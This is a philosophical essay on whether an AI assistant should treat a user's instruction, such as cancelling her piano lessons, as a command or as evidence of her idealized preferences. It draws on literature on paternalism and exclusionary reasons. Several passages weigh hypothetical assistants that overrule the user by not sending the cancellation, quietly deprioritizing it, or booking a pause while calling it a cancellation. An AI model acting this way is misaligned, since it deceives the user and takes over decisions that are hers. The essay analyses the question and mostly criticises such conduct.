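# Instructions as Commands and Instructions as Evidence of Preferences in AI Assistants

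## Instructions, preferences and idealized preferences

An AI assistant is a program that carries out tasks a person gives it in ordinary language. Usually, what she tells it to do is what she wants. When the two differ, it matters whether her instruction is a decision that settles what the assistant should do or information, possibly misleading, about what she wants.

Suppose Mara has played the piano for two years, with a lesson every week. One evening, after a bad lesson, she tells her assistant to cancel all future lessons, without asking for its opinion. The assistant handles her calendar and mail, so it can cancel them with one message to the teacher. It also has two years of her remarks on file. She has called the piano the best part of her week, and twice she talked of quitting after a bad lesson but later said she was glad she hadn't. The assistant therefore has decent reason to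 think that Mara would, on reflection, keep the lessons.

Mara gave the assistant an instruction, and it would still be one if she had worded it as a polite question. It expresses her will, meaning what she has decided, which is distinct from what would be good for her.

### What the assistant could aim at

Researchers speak of "aligning" an AI system with human values, but the phrase doesn't specify what the system should follow. Iason Gabriel's *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) distinguishes six possible targets, mostly for the simple case of one person and one machine. In Mara's case, these targets lead to different answers, or at least to different ways of reaching an answer.

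The first target is the instruction itself, where the system does what the person instructs it to do. Gabriel illustrates the risk with King Midas, who asked that everything he touched turn to gold and got exactly that. He also mentions an artificial agent that researchers trained to maximize its score in the computer game CoastRunners. It went round in circles forever, scoring well but never finishing the race. He reports fairly clear agreement among technical researchers that nobody wants extreme literalism. A literal assistant would cancel Mara's lessons tonight, even if waiting until Friday would save her the cancellation fee.

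Perhaps the system should follow the intention behind the words. This is harder, since the system needs some grasp of the language, culture and institutions that let people understand what others leave unsaid. Mara might have meant only the lessons that fall during her holiday, and an assistant that tracked her intention would work that out, or ask. But if she means to stop for good, her intention and her instruction both point to cancelling, and an assistant that keeps the lessons going has understood her and acted against her instruction. The Midas story is about misreading, so it does not support an assistant that reads Mara correctly and disagrees with her. People on every side of the dispute can accept that an assistant should take instructions in the sense the user meant them.

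Gabriel does not stop at intentions, because a person can clearly intend something irrational or misinformed. He next considers revealed preferences, which are the preferences a person's behaviour shows. A system with this target watches what a person does, works out what she seems to be pursuing, and helps her get it. Mara has turned up nearly every week for two years and has paid every bill, so an assistant with this target would probably keep the lessons.

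This conclusion is only probable, though. Gabriel cites a problem that the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell called degeneracy, which is that many different sets of goals would make any given behaviour the best choice. Mara's attendance fits a reluctance to disappoint her teacher about as well as it fits a love of music. Telling the assistant to cancel is also part of her behaviour, and the theory gives no rule for weighing one evening's instruction against a hundred lessons. Revealed preferences are also reliable only for choices people have faced, and Mara has never before gone through with quitting.

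More basically, people choose badly, and it is unclear why their past choices should have authority over what a machine does for them. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, since preferences can be underspecified, misinformed, harmful or adaptive. Adaptive preferences are those people have lowered to fit poor circumstances, so that they want less than they would have wanted with a fair range of options. Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, adds that people often act against their stated preferences, sometimes because their surroundings leave them little choice. She cites two decision experiments in which about half of the participants made choices that standard models of rational preference cannot accommodate. If that is at all typical, an assistant that infers a stable preference from Mara's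 record may be inferring one she does not have.

Gabriel's fourth target, informed preferences (ideal preferences in his abstract), is meant to repair this. The system does what the person would want it to do if she were rational and informed. The broader term "idealized preferences" covers what a person would want if she were better informed, more reflective or more consistent, which are three separate improvements. A better informed Mara might know that most pupils stall for a few months at her stage. A more reflective Mara might just be Mara a few days later, when she is no longer annoyed. A more consistent Mara would notice that she has promised to play at her sister's wedding and can't do it without lessons. All three improvements favour the piano here, but in other cases they may conflict, and then somebody has to decide which one counts.

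Nobody can observe an idealized preference, either. Gabriel says that the system would have to correct the preferences it observes, so the method would no longer be strictly empirical. The assistant has to use Mara's actual remarks to estimate what an improved Mara would want.

Idealizing someone's preferences also does not guarantee that they will be good for her. Gabriel draws on David Hume, who held that a person can be fully informed and reason well about means while pursuing any goal, even a self-destructive one. Some philosophers reply that goals themselves can be irrational, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass. An assistant built on this stronger notion of rationality could correct more of what Mara wants, but it would need a view about which pursuits are worth having. The more such views shape the result, the less it deserves to be called her preference. Gabriel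 regards the stronger notion as contested and indeterminate, and moves on to a target that he thinks people disagree about less.

That target is interest, or well-being, so the system does what is objectively best for the person. Common accounts of well-being include health, security, education, social relationships, a sense of self-worth and autonomy. What is best for Mara depends on facts that the story so far leaves out. If the lessons are wrecking her sleep or her finances, cancelling may be in her interest even though an informed Mara would still choose to continue. If they are the one evening she spends in company, keeping them may be better for her. Because autonomy is part of well-being, overruling her reduces her well-being in that respect whether or not the lessons continue.

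Gabriel's last target is values, where the system does what it morally ought to do, as defined by the individual or society. He favours a principle-based approach to this, partly because it can combine some direction by the user with fixed limits, as in John Stuart Mill's principle that people should be free to act as they wish unless they harm others. This target mostly leaves open how the assistant should treat Mara's instruction, because somebody still has to specify how much authority a moral principle gives that instruction before the assistant can apply the principle to her.

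The conflict in Mara's case, then, is between her instruction, correctly understood, and the assistant's estimate of her idealized preferences. Her revealed preferences are part of the evidence for that estimate. Her interest is a separate matter, and an assistant that overrules her on that basis makes a bolder claim than one that says she would agree with it next week.

### Paternalism without force

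If the assistant keeps the lessons, the obvious complaint is that it is paternalistic. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the usual definition, in which a state or an individual interferes with another person against her will and defends this by claiming that she will be better off or safe from harm. Its more careful analysis has three conditions: the act or omission interferes with the person's liberty or autonomy; the paternalist does it without her consent; and he does it only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

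Because Dworkin's third condition includes promoting a person's "values", a system that serves Mara's idealized preferences can still be paternalistic, even if those preferences are her own and it isn't imposing anyone else's idea of the good on her. It is closer to what Dworkin calls weak paternalism, which interferes with the means people choose when those means would defeat their own ends. Strong paternalism overrides ends that it takes to be mistaken. Keeping the lessons because Mara wants to play at the wedding would be weak paternalism, while keeping them because music is a worthier use of an evening than television would be strong.

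*Internal and External Paternalism* uses a different definition, on which the paternalist may act against the person's will, without her consent, or contrary to her values, preferences or desires. These conditions usually occur together. But the assistant that keeps Mara's lessons acts against her will and, if its estimate is right, in line with her values.

It is less obvious that the assistant interferes with her liberty. It only has to leave a message unsent. It doesn't threaten her or lock her out of anything, and she can still phone the teacher herself. Dworkin calls the interference condition the trickiest of the three and is unsure about a similar case, in which a wife hides her sleeping pills so that her potentially suicidal husband cannot use them.

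Other philosophers drop the condition. Begon's survey *Recent Work on: Paternalism* describes Seana Shiffrin's account, on which A acts paternalistically when she substitutes her judgment for B's, in a matter that is legitimately B's to control, because she thinks her own is better. In Shiffrin's example, which involves no force, someone asks you for help putting up shelves, and you refuse because you think it would do him good to learn carpentry and don't trust him to learn without a push. Jonathan Quong raised the case of a man who won't lend a friend £50 because he fears the friend will spend it on heroin. Quong meant this as an objection to Shiffrin's account, since the money is the lender's and so, apparently, is the decision. Begon thinks the account can handle the case, because the refusal is aimed at what the friend does to his own body, which is his to control.

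A friend who has £50 is not obliged to lend it, and the reluctant carpenter may have had other plans for Saturday. Mara's assistant has no plans of its own. Its job is to handle her appointments, and she may well assume that it sent the message. If it says nothing and the lessons continue, it is also withholding information about her own arrangements. Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information that a person has a right to, among the clear cases of interference, so a quiet failure to cancel is easier to classify as interference than an open refusal. An open refusal ("I won't do it, but here is the number") is closer to the case of the carpenter and the shelves.

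The amount of force used also doesn't determine how bad a paternalistic act is. Cornell argues in *A Third Theory of Paternalism* that a more coercive act can be less objectionable than a less coercive one. An assistant can get its preferred result in many ways without coercion. For example, it can put the task at the bottom of the list, or book a one-month pause and call it a cancellation.

The assistant could also argue with her. On Shiffrin's account, as Begon reports it, reasoned persuasion respects the other person's agency and so is not paternalistic. George Tsai disagrees, because offering reasons can pre-empt someone's own deliberation and express distrust of her ability to weigh them. One sentence reminding Mara that she was glad the last two times seems harmless to most people, but a reminder with every instruction would be harder to defend.

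### Two questions, two views

The assistant should often ask whether she is sure, and often that will end the matter, because she says "actually, leave it". But suppose she says yes, cancel them, and the assistant's estimate of her idealized preferences hardly changes, since she was sure the last two times as well. One question is what should govern when the instruction and that estimate still diverge.

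The other question is whether it matters why the assistant complies when the instruction and its estimate of her preferences agree. Suppose the remarks on file instead lead the assistant to estimate that Mara would be glad to give up the piano. She tells it to cancel, and it does. It may have cancelled because she told it to, or because it estimated that cancelling best fit what she wants. The teacher receives the same message either way.

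Groll (2012), in *Paternalism, Respect, and the Will*, argues that one can disrespect a person's will even while doing what she wills because she wills it. He writes about human relationships, especially those between doctors and patients. He quotes five well-known definitions of paternalism, including Dworkin's, and finds that they all assume a paternalist acts against the other person's will. Nobody has acted against Mara's will in the second version of the case, so the standard definition suggests that she hasn't been treated paternalistically. In work on AI, London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, propose a formal model of what it takes for an AI system to assist someone. They want the model to distinguish real assistance from cases in which system and user pursue the same goal but for morally problematic reasons.

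The two assistants behave alike only as long as Mara's instruction agrees with the second assistant's estimate of her preferences. Mara can't tell which assistant she has just by seeing that her lessons are off. It is a separate and more contested question whether anything is wrong with the second assistant beyond what it would do if the instruction and the estimate disagreed.

Two positions answer both questions. The command view holds that a competent user's instruction about her own affairs is authoritative for the assistant, so Mara's lessons end because she said so. The evidence view holds that the instruction matters because of what it shows about her preferences. Its best-known formal version is the assistance game, a model in which a machine tries to satisfy a person's preferences while uncertain what they are. An evidence-view assistant may obey nearly all the time, because what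 people say they want is usually excellent evidence of what they want. But it obeys only when the evidence as a whole supports doing so, and in Mara's case the evidence arguably supports continuing the lessons.

### Whose instructions, and about what

The dispute is sharpest when competent adults are deciding things that mainly affect themselves, and other cases would confuse it. If Mara told the assistant to forge a reference or empty her brother's bank account, it would have reasons to refuse that have nothing to do with her own good. The word "mainly" is needed because almost every decision affects someone else too. The piano teacher loses a pupil, but Mara never owed it to him to keep taking lessons indefinitely.

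*Introduction*, Coons and Weber's opening chapter in a volume on paternalism, quotes Mill's classic statement on competence, that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for interfering with him. Mill did not extend this to children. According to Dworkin, Mill put the burden of proof on the paternalist when the other person is an adult of sound mind, but on whoever resists paternalism when that person is a child. Groll notes that competence is relative to a decision. Someone who can't follow the terms of a mortgage may still be able to decide about piano lessons.

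Soft paternalism permits protecting people from choices that are not really voluntary, as when a man steps onto a rotten bridge without knowing its condition, but forbids interfering with voluntary ones. In Joel Feinberg's version, as Begon describes it, a choice can fall short of being voluntary because of coercion, ignorance of relevant facts, careless reasoning or a disturbed emotional state. Few decisions are free of all of these, so Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. Critics object that whether interference is permissible then depends heavily on where one draws the line. Begon adds that drawing it can itself be paternalistic, a way of dismissing people whose choices one already distrusts.

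Mara was annoyed when she gave the instruction, but the case is meant to be one in which annoyance doesn't make her choice involuntary. She knows what the lessons are, what they cost and what she would be giving up, and she has decided to stop. If annoyance were enough to make a choice involuntary, an assistant could always justify overruling her by citing her state of mind.

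## Groll's two ways of doing what someone wants because she wants it

Groll also begins with competence. He describes two hospital patients who refuse the same operation, one competent to make the decision and the other not. Either refusal can settle what happens, but he argues that they do so in different ways.

### Bob and Carl

Bob has had a stroke and won't get enough nutrition to survive without surgery to place a feeding tube. He understands that the risks are minimal and the benefits large, but he refuses because he doesn't think the surgery is worth the risk. Groll assumes everyone will agree that the doctor may try to change Bob's mind but should not operate.

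Carl needs the same tube and refuses it just as firmly. He is somewhat confused about where he is and why, has conspiratorial beliefs about his doctor, and doesn't adequately grasp the risks and benefits. He has never been competent to make such decisions, so he left no earlier instructions that could settle the matter, and a surrogate has to decide for him. Suppose she thinks that, leaving his wishes aside, the tube would be best for him, but she gives his refusal more weight than everything else combined and turns the surgery down.

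Bob's doctor and Carl's surrogate could both say that he needs the tube but insists he doesn't want it. Unlike Carl, Bob has authority over the decision. His refusal works like an order that only he is entitled to give, which makes his will structurally decisive: it settles what the doctor should do by excluding considerations of what is good for him, rather than outweighing them. She has a reason to obey whether or not the refusal benefits him, and she can't set it aside by showing that it is bad for him.

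Carl cannot give such an order, so his surrogate only has to decide what would be good for him, but his refusal still matters to that decision. Surgery against his will may do more harm than good, especially where a treatment needs the patient's continuing cooperation, as dialysis does. Groll also thinks that shaping one's own life can be part of a person's good even when he falls short of medical competence. In either case, the surrogate counts Carl's refusal as one component of his good. If the refusal determines which option is best for him, his will is substantially decisive.

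At medical ethics conferences, Groll heard some clinicians claim that an incompetent patient's current wishes count for nothing, while others claimed that respecting the patient's autonomy was still central. He thinks each side was partly right, because Carl's refusal has no weight as an order but may have a great deal of weight as part of Carl's own good.

Not everyone would give Carl a surrogate. Barclay (2024), in *Paternalism, Supported Decision-Making, and Expressive Respect*, uses Groll's distinction to separate two ways of helping people with cognitive disabilities. In supported decision-making, helpers explain the options and the person's own decision is structurally decisive. In surrogate decision-making, the person's wishes are at most "substantively decisive", her term for the same idea. She reports that many disability scholars and advocates want support to replace surrogates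 almost entirely, but she argues that a surrogate sometimes shows more respect. Both sides disagree about who has authority over a decision, but both can use Groll's account of what having authority involves.

### Orders and testimony

Contrary evidence affects testimony differently from orders. If a geologist tells a hiker that a spring is safe to drink from, the hiker has a reason to believe it. That reason weakens if he finds a dead sheep upstream, and it disappears if he learns that the water is poisonous. Groll points out that it makes no sense to tell someone that her claim is false but that her making it is still an independent reason to believe it.

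We can sensibly tell someone that her demand will do no good but that her making it is still a reason to comply. Bob's refusal of the tube has the same force even if his doctor is certain he would be better off with it. On the evidence view, Mara's instruction to cancel her piano lessons is like the geologist's word, so every fond remark about the piano in her assistant's files weakens it. Those remarks don't weaken it on the command view, where the instruction is like Bob's refusal.

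Groll makes this claim about particular demands. He leaves open whether the general practice of giving competent patients this authority has to be justified by the good it does them. Mill and Joseph Raz defended versions of that idea, and Feinberg was among its critics. So one could think that patients have authority because they usually know best, and still hold that a doctor should obey a patient who is wrong in a particular case.

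### Reasons not to act on reasons

The idea of excluding a consideration instead of outweighing it comes from Raz, a legal philosopher, who called a reason not to act on certain other reasons an exclusionary reason. *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons* (Himma, 2024) quotes at length his example of Ann, whose friend offers her an investment that she must accept by midnight. The investment is complicated and may be very good, but Ann has had a long and upsetting day and doesn't trust her judgment. Her friend objects that refusing to consider the offer amounts to rejecting it. Ann agrees and rejects it, but she denies having found the reasons against it stronger. She has a reason not to act on the offer's merits at all. *Paternalism and Exclusion* (Van Oosterum, 2024) gives a shorter version in which Ann is a banker.

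The merits of the investment are first-order reasons for and against accepting it. Ann's exhaustion is a second-order reason because it bears on whether to act on the first-order ones, without making the investment any worse.

Another of Raz's characters, Colin, is closer to Bob's doctor, because he owes it to someone else to exclude certain reasons. Colin has promised his wife that he will choose their son's school based only on the boy's interests. If paying for a private school would prevent him from writing a book, that is a real reason against the school, but he has promised not to act on it. *The Point of Exclusionary Reasons* (Heuer, 2023) explains that Raz called some obligations "protected reasons", which combine an ordinary reason to do something with an exclusionary reason not to act on certain other reasons. On Groll's account, Bob's refusal has the same structure. It is a reason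 not to operate, and it also bars the doctor from acting against it for Bob's own good.

Himma doubts that anyone ever needs exclusionary reasons to decide what to do. He argues that Ann's decision fits just as well with ordinary weighing. This seems right about Ann, since being too tired to judge a complicated deal makes her more likely to regret accepting it, and that is an ordinary reason to say no. Bob's doctor is harder to fit into this pattern, because Bob is entitled to decide even if she is well rested and correct about the tube.

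### What "against his will" leaves out

Groll raises two problems for the usual requirement that paternalism involve acting against the other person's will. Both involve Ernest, who is in debt, and his friend Sabina.

In the first case, Sabina secretly pays down Ernest's debt. He would be very upset if he knew, but it has never occurred to him that anyone might do this, so he has no will on the matter for her to act against. She still seems paternalistic, especially if she works to keep him from finding out. Similarly, a surgeon can't avoid being paternalistic by operating on Bob before he learns that he needs a tube. A defender of the usual definition could count what Ernest would have said if asked as his will. Groll mentions this repair but suspects that it would count too many actions as paternalistic.

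In the second case, Ernest desperately wants help but hasn't got around to asking. Sabina pays the debt without considering what he wants, so she does what he wants only by luck. But Ernest may want her help only if he has first given permission, in which case she has acted against his will. Groll therefore adjusts the story so that Ernest is embarrassed and would like the problem to disappear without anyone considering his wishes, which is what happens. Sabina still shows at least a paternalistic attitude, and the usual definition can't explain why.

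The definition in *Internal and External Paternalism* also covers someone who acts "with indifference" to another person's values, preferences or desires. This clause would apply to Sabina, but not to someone who considers another person's wishes very carefully and still doesn't let those wishes settle the matter, which is the case that interests Groll most.

Groll claims only that these problems point to a better definition, not that they refute the usual one. In both stories, Sabina's fault is that Ernest's will did not determine what she did. Under Groll's "decisive reason criterion", one person acts paternalistically toward another when she acts for his good but does not treat his will as structurally decisive about what she should do.

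### "I have decided"

Now suppose that Bob's doctor counts his refusal as part of what is good for him. She weighs it against the benefits of the tube and concludes that, given how he feels, he is better off without the tube. She tells him she has decided that he should not have surgery, because he does not want it. Groll imagines Bob replying, "It was not your decision to make!"

The doctor has done what Bob wants because he wants it, so she has not acted paternalistically under the usual definition. Under Groll's criterion she has, because she treated Bob's will as a factor in her own judgment about his welfare when it should have made that judgment irrelevant.

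Groll accepts that the same criterion makes Carl's surrogate paternalistic. He thinks that deciding solely by reference to another person's good is paternalistic by nature, but that it is perfectly proper in Carl's case. He doesn't mind if others reserve "paternalism" for other cases and call the doctor's failing something else. But he does insist on a presumption that anyone who acts for a person's good without treating that person's will as structurally decisive owes a justification. Bob's doctor doesn't seem to have one, whereas a nurse in a psychiatric institution may have one immediately, and it may even apply to the institution as a whole instead of to each decision.

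### Authority or sound judgment

We still need to explain why the surrogate may do what the doctor may not. The natural explanation is that Bob has a right to make the decision and Carl doesn't. Groll calls this the authority account. In its more careful version, anyone whose will is intact has authority over matters of his own good.

This authority has limits. A hundred dollars from your wallet might be good for me, but wanting it gives me no claim to it. I can demand only that you not make decisions purely out of concern for my good. So Bob can refuse surgery but cannot always insist on having it. The doctor may have reasons for declining that have nothing to do with him, but she can't decline for his own good.

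Groll tests the account on two employers. Eleanor owns a large company and is thinking of banning trans fats from its cafeteria, purely for the good of her employees. She surveys them, and they unanimously oppose the ban, though not for any particularly good reasons. She bans trans fats anyway. Groll expects many readers to find this unjustified, even though most would not object if she had done it to cut the company's health-care costs. On the authority account, the ban is unjustified only if her employees have a moral right that she not set the menu for their own good. That seems to him too strong a claim to need for a case about a cafeteria, since someone could be confident that Eleanor acted badly while having few views about what rights people have.

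Zella also owns a large company, but her employees petition her to ban trans fats because it would be good for them. She is persuaded and bans them. She regards her employees' wills as intact. She treats what they want as substantially decisive but not as structurally decisive, since she doesn't believe she needs their permission to enact such a policy. She therefore acts paternalistically by Groll's criterion, though he finds her conduct permissible. Anyone who uses his argument against an AI assistant that weighs its user's wishes and then complies has to show that the assistant is like Bob's doctor and not like Zella.

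The two employers together are awkward for the authority account. If having an intact will gives people authority over their own good, then both sets of employees have it, and Zella acts wrongly too. If they lack it, Eleanor does nothing wrong. A defender could revise the verdict on Zella and say that the ban is fine but that she shouldn't adopt it as a kind of benevolent overseer. Groll recognizes that this would rescue the account, but he prefers to keep both of his original verdicts and look for another explanation.

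On his alternative, the sound judgment account, whether paternalism is permissible depends on the paternalist's attitude. Suppose someone has an intact will and the paternalist does not treat it as structurally decisive. Her paternalism is impermissible if part of her reason is a belief that he will probably fail to exercise a capacity for sound judgment. It is enough that she thinks her own judgment is better, or that she has noticed something he missed. Eleanor overrules her employees because she thinks they are wrong about trans fats. Zella has no such belief, since they have just shown what she regards as good judgment. Carl lacks the relevant capacity, so he cannot fail to exercise it.

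It isn't clear that this account condemns Bob's doctor. Groll describes her as believing that Bob has a capacity for sound judgment and isn't using it, and Barclay also reads her as distrusting him, but the case works without that distrust. A doctor could think Bob assesses risks as well as she does, but still regard the decision as hers, weigh his refusal, and announce that she has decided to accept it. Her attitude would be the same as Zella's, so the sound judgment account gives no reason to call her conduct impermissible, even though Bob could make the same protest to her.

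Groll concedes part of this in a footnote, where he says he is unsure whether the sound judgment account should replace the authority account or supplement it. He finds the sound judgment account less intuitive where the person clearly has a right to make the choice. Supplementing looks more promising. Bob has a right to decide what happens to his body, and a doctor who takes over that decision wrongs him whatever she thinks of his judgment. Zella's employees have no comparable right over the menu, so what matters in their case is whether Zella treats them as incapable of sound judgment about lunch.

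It is easy to see what a paternalist does wrong when she has no good grounds for doubting someone's judgment. But often she has excellent grounds, and most people still think she shouldn't intervene. Groll does not explain why, and says that an answer would require an account of what is valuable about autonomy. Enoch (2016) points out in *What's Wrong with Paternalism* that a belief that someone will choose badly is hard to fault if it is true and well supported, so the doubt itself is probably not the problem.

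### Van Oosterum's dilemma

Most philosophers who write about paternalism think it is wrong *pro tanto*, meaning that there is always a reason against it but other considerations can sometimes justify it. Van Oosterum argues that exclusionary reasons cannot make paternalism wrong in this way.

He distinguishes two kinds of exclusion. On the version he finds in Groll, a person's good remains a reason, but others should not be motivated by it. On the stronger version, which he attributes to Jonathan Parry, people have a moral power to make their own good inadmissible as a justification, much as they control the use of their property. Grill (2015), in *Antipaternalism as a Filter on Reasons*, holds a related view, that antipaternalism prevents certain facts from serving as reasons when they otherwise would.

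Van Oosterum tests both versions on a case he adapts from Richard Arneson and calls Pouting Young Adult. Tom is unreasonably distressed at some disappointment, such as losing out on a job or learning that somebody else adopted the rabbit he had hoped to take home. He intends to end his life to express how he feels. He knows he would probably change his mind later, and his friends have tried to dissuade him. By stipulation, he is neither mentally ill nor incompetent to decide. Van Oosterum thinks stopping him would be justified.

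If Tom's will excludes every consideration of his own good, however weighty, then nobody may stop him for his own sake. Even committed antipaternalists might find that hard to accept. If instead his good can defeat the exclusion when enough is at stake, then the exclusion competes with the reasons it was supposed to exclude, and becomes just another reason to be weighed against them. Raz himself wrote that exclusionary reasons that had to compete in this way would "lose distinctiveness".

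One could object that Tom isn't competent, since it is hard to believe that a competent person would die over a rabbit. In medicine, too, the standard of competence usually rises with the risk of the decision. But this objection leaves most of the problem unsolved. If the size of the harm helps determine whether someone counts as competent, other people are already weighing his good against his will before they decide whether to obey him.

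Protected reasons are defeasible, but that does not help much either. In Heuer's example, a promise to meet a friend for lunch gives way when an elderly relative urgently needs help. The promise presumably never excluded reasons of that kind. In Tom's case, the weightiest reason for stopping him is his own good, which his will does exclude. Someone could stop him for his family's sake, but that would not be paternalistic.

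Colin's promise suggests a better reply. The promise excludes his interest in writing a book but not considerations of justice to other people, so exclusionary reasons can have a limited scope. Perhaps Tom's will excludes ordinary considerations of his good but not the prevention of his death. Van Oosterum calls this limit somewhat ad hoc. He looks for a principled boundary in each of three standard theories of well-being and doesn't find one.

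If well-being consists of a list of objective goods, such as knowledge and friendship, someone has to say which of them a person's will can exclude and when. If it consists of pleasure and the absence of pain, the exclusion might lapse above some threshold of suffering. But it is unclear where that threshold should lie, or why death should pass it when excruciating pain doesn't. If well-being consists of satisfied desires, the exclusion might protect only informed desires. But stopping Tom would seem right even if he were fully informed.

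Van Oosterum's complaint that thresholds are vague also applies to his own alternative, which requires people to judge when a given amount of well-being outweighs a given exercise of autonomy but gives them no scale for doing so. His other objection to thresholds is stronger. Exclusion was attractive because it let each person decide how much pain and pleasure to accept in her own life, and a limit imposed from outside takes away some of that control.

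A defender of exclusion could accept that loss in extreme cases, and the exclusion that remained would still be more than a weight. Below the threshold, considerations of a person's good would not count against her will, however many there were. Mara's piano lessons fall below any threshold that Tom's case could justify. An assistant that followed such a rule would cancel them without considering whether she would be happier playing, while one that weighed her good against her will would have to consider her good every time she gave an instruction.

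Van Oosterum discusses another reply, based on David Owens's distinction between wronging someone and doing the wrong thing. A man who breaks a promise to a friend because he stops to help someone hit by a car has wronged his friend but done the right thing. Perhaps someone who stops Tom likewise wrongs him but does the right thing. Van Oosterum answers that Parry cannot say this, because on Parry's view Tom's good can no longer justify stopping him. He doesn't test the reply on Groll's version, where it looks more promising, since Tom's good can still justify the act even if it shouldn't be the rescuer's motive. But the reply would then have the odd implication that a friend who pulls Tom back because she cares about him has wronged him, and might even owe him an apology.

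Van Oosterum prefers an account without exclusion. On his view, a person's good is always a valid reason to intervene, her autonomy is a reason not to, and the two compete directly. He adds to this familiar picture the idea of a modifier, a fact that is not itself a reason but makes one stronger or weaker. Rush-hour traffic weakens a reason to go out for fried chicken. Being the only person nearby strengthens a reason to help a stranger. In Tom's case, the good life he may have ahead of him strengthens the reason to intervene, while how little the choice matters to him weakens the reason to leave him alone. A close friendship might further strengthen the case for intervening.

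Paternalism is then wrong when someone acts for another person's good even though a stronger reason outweighs it. If reasons of autonomy are usually stronger, paternalism is usually wrong. One might object that even weighing these reasons is meddling in someone else's business. Van Oosterum replies that this depends on why autonomy is valuable. If its value lies in how people exercise it, some choices will deserve more deference than others. A Jehovah's Witness who refuses a blood transfusion is expressing a religious belief, so overriding the refusal is a serious matter, whereas Tom's decision expresses nothing comparable.

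This approach handles Tom's case well but has trouble with Bob's. The doctor who weighs Bob's refusal, finds that it outweighs the other reasons and leaves him alone has not acted on any defeated reason. On van Oosterum's view she has therefore done nothing wrong, and the distinction Groll set out to draw disappears. Someone who thinks Bob was right to protest has a reason to keep some kind of exclusion despite the difficulties over Tom, while someone who thinks Bob was just being touchy can weigh reasons and avoid the dilemma.

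### Whether paternalism violates a right

Groll's later paper, *Paternalism and Rights* (2018), defends the view that paternalism toward competent adults is always *pro tanto* wrong because it always violates a right. He counts "an earlier time-slice of me" among those who have denied this. He says he is now more or less convinced by critics who reject the idea that an insulting motive makes paternalism wrong. The sound judgment account depended on an idea of that kind, so he has largely given up his 2012 explanation of the difference between Eleanor and Zella.

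His new cases involve Fatima, who loves loud concerts and ignores her doctors' warnings that she may lose her hearing within a year unless she wears earplugs. If her friend Rob hides her car keys to keep her at home, he violates her property rights. If she needs to borrow Rob's car and he hides his own keys, he violates no property right, yet he still seems to be acting paternalistically.

To explain this, Groll proposes that competent adults have a right to be the only ones who act solely, or overridingly, for the sake of their own good. Other people may help, but they need authorization. Rob had no authorization, so he wronged Fatima even though the keys were his own. A father who keeps his ten-year-old daughter away from the same concert does not wrong her, because she isn't yet competent to decide. Groll leaves open whether the right protects an important interest or belongs to people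 simply as rational beings who set their own ends.

Groll suspects that rival explanations rely on rights without admitting it. Many philosophers hold that a paternalist substitutes his judgment for someone else's. But substitution isn't wrong in itself. In ice hockey, for example, it just means that one player replaces another. Anyone who complains that Rob has substituted his judgment for Fatima's implies that the judgment was hers to make.

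The right isn't absolute, so it can give way in a case like Tom's. It might also distinguish the two employers without any mention of distrust, since Zella's employees petitioned for the ban and Eleanor's opposed it. But the 2018 paper doesn't return to Zella, and her case doesn't fit easily, because she didn't think she needed authorization, even though her employees may have given it.

An obvious difficulty is that people give presents, throw surprise parties and donate to charity mainly for the good of others, and few people think this violates anyone's rights. Groll answers that the giver normally has implicit authorization. Romantic partners give each other broad permission to look after one another. Students authorize a professor to design a course partly for their good, which can include requiring drafts they would rather not write.

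Sheintul (2022), in *On the Normative Connection between Paternalism and Rights*, finds this unconvincing. Amy knows that her co-worker Sam enjoys reading, so she buys him a book for his birthday. If she has infringed his right, even permissibly, she should owe him something, such as an apology, but she plainly doesn't. Nor has Sam waived the right. He never said so, and co-workers aren't close enough for a waiver to be automatic. Groll could reply that authorization can come from custom as well as from closeness, and that birthday presents are customary in many offices. That would answer the example, but it would also make authorization so easy to get that it might do little to explain why some kindnesses are wrong.

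Sheintul changes the case to find out what does explain it. This time Sam has told Amy that he dislikes reading and doesn't want a book, and she gives him one anyway because she thinks he is missing out. Amy acts for his good in both versions, but Sheintul argues that the second is objectionable because Amy ignores a decision that was his to make. If paternalism violates any particular right, it is a right against others taking over matters within one's own sphere of legitimate agency. On this view, Rob wrongs Fatima because choices about her hearing belong to her. Sheintul doesn't claim that this right exists, only that it is a better candidate than Groll's.

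Her proposal handles gifts more easily, but it requires a boundary around each person's sphere, and Groll designed his right so that he would not have to draw one. Sheintul offers a starting list that includes health, education, recreation, relationships and personal possessions. Bob's feeding tube and Mara's piano lessons clearly fall inside their respective spheres.

The doctor who told Bob that she had decided may still have violated one right but not the other. She acted solely for his good and without his authorization, so she violated the right Groll describes. Whether she violated Sheintul's depends on what counts as taking over, which for Sheintul includes replacing or ignoring the exercise of someone's agency. The doctor did not ignore Bob's refusal, since she gave it more weight than anything else. She may have replaced his decision with her own, but her decision was the same as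 his.

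## The case for treating instructions as commands

Bob told his doctor that the decision wasn't hers to make, and he could have objected in the same way even if she had decided well. Under the command view, Mara can make the same complaint about an assistant that overrules her. Defenders of this view must explain where her authority comes from and why it doesn't weaken when the assistant has good evidence that she is making a mistake.

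### The standing to make a demand

In *The Value of Autonomy and Autonomy of the Will*, Stephen Darwall (2006) compares a daughter's refusal of healthy food as a small child with her refusal in middle age. When she is small, her parents may decide purely by what is good for her, and her protest matters mainly as evidence of how unpleasant the meal will be. When she comes home in middle age and turns down broccoli, her parents should let her refusal decide the matter, and even urging her to eat over her protests would be objectionable.

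One explanation is that making her own choices has become part of her well-being. Darwall agrees that it has, but doesn't think this explains enough. Suppose her parents take full account of it and still conclude that she would be better off eating her greens. He thinks they would almost certainly be wrong. But even if they were right, they would fail to respect her, because she has the authority to demand, within limits, that others let her make her own choices. An assistant that counted Mara's independence as a large benefit, weighed it with the other benefits and then let her quit would be reasoning as these parents do.

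Darwall's claim also differs from the claim that autonomy is valuable and we should have more of it. He imagines a case where, if you interfered with A's choice, B would be so shocked that he would not interfere with C's. There is one interference either way, so someone who only counts interferences has no reason to prefer either course. But if A has a claim against you, you have a reason not to interfere with her, whatever B does next. Likewise, a company couldn't justify overruling Mara by saying that her reaction would teach it to overrule fewer people later.

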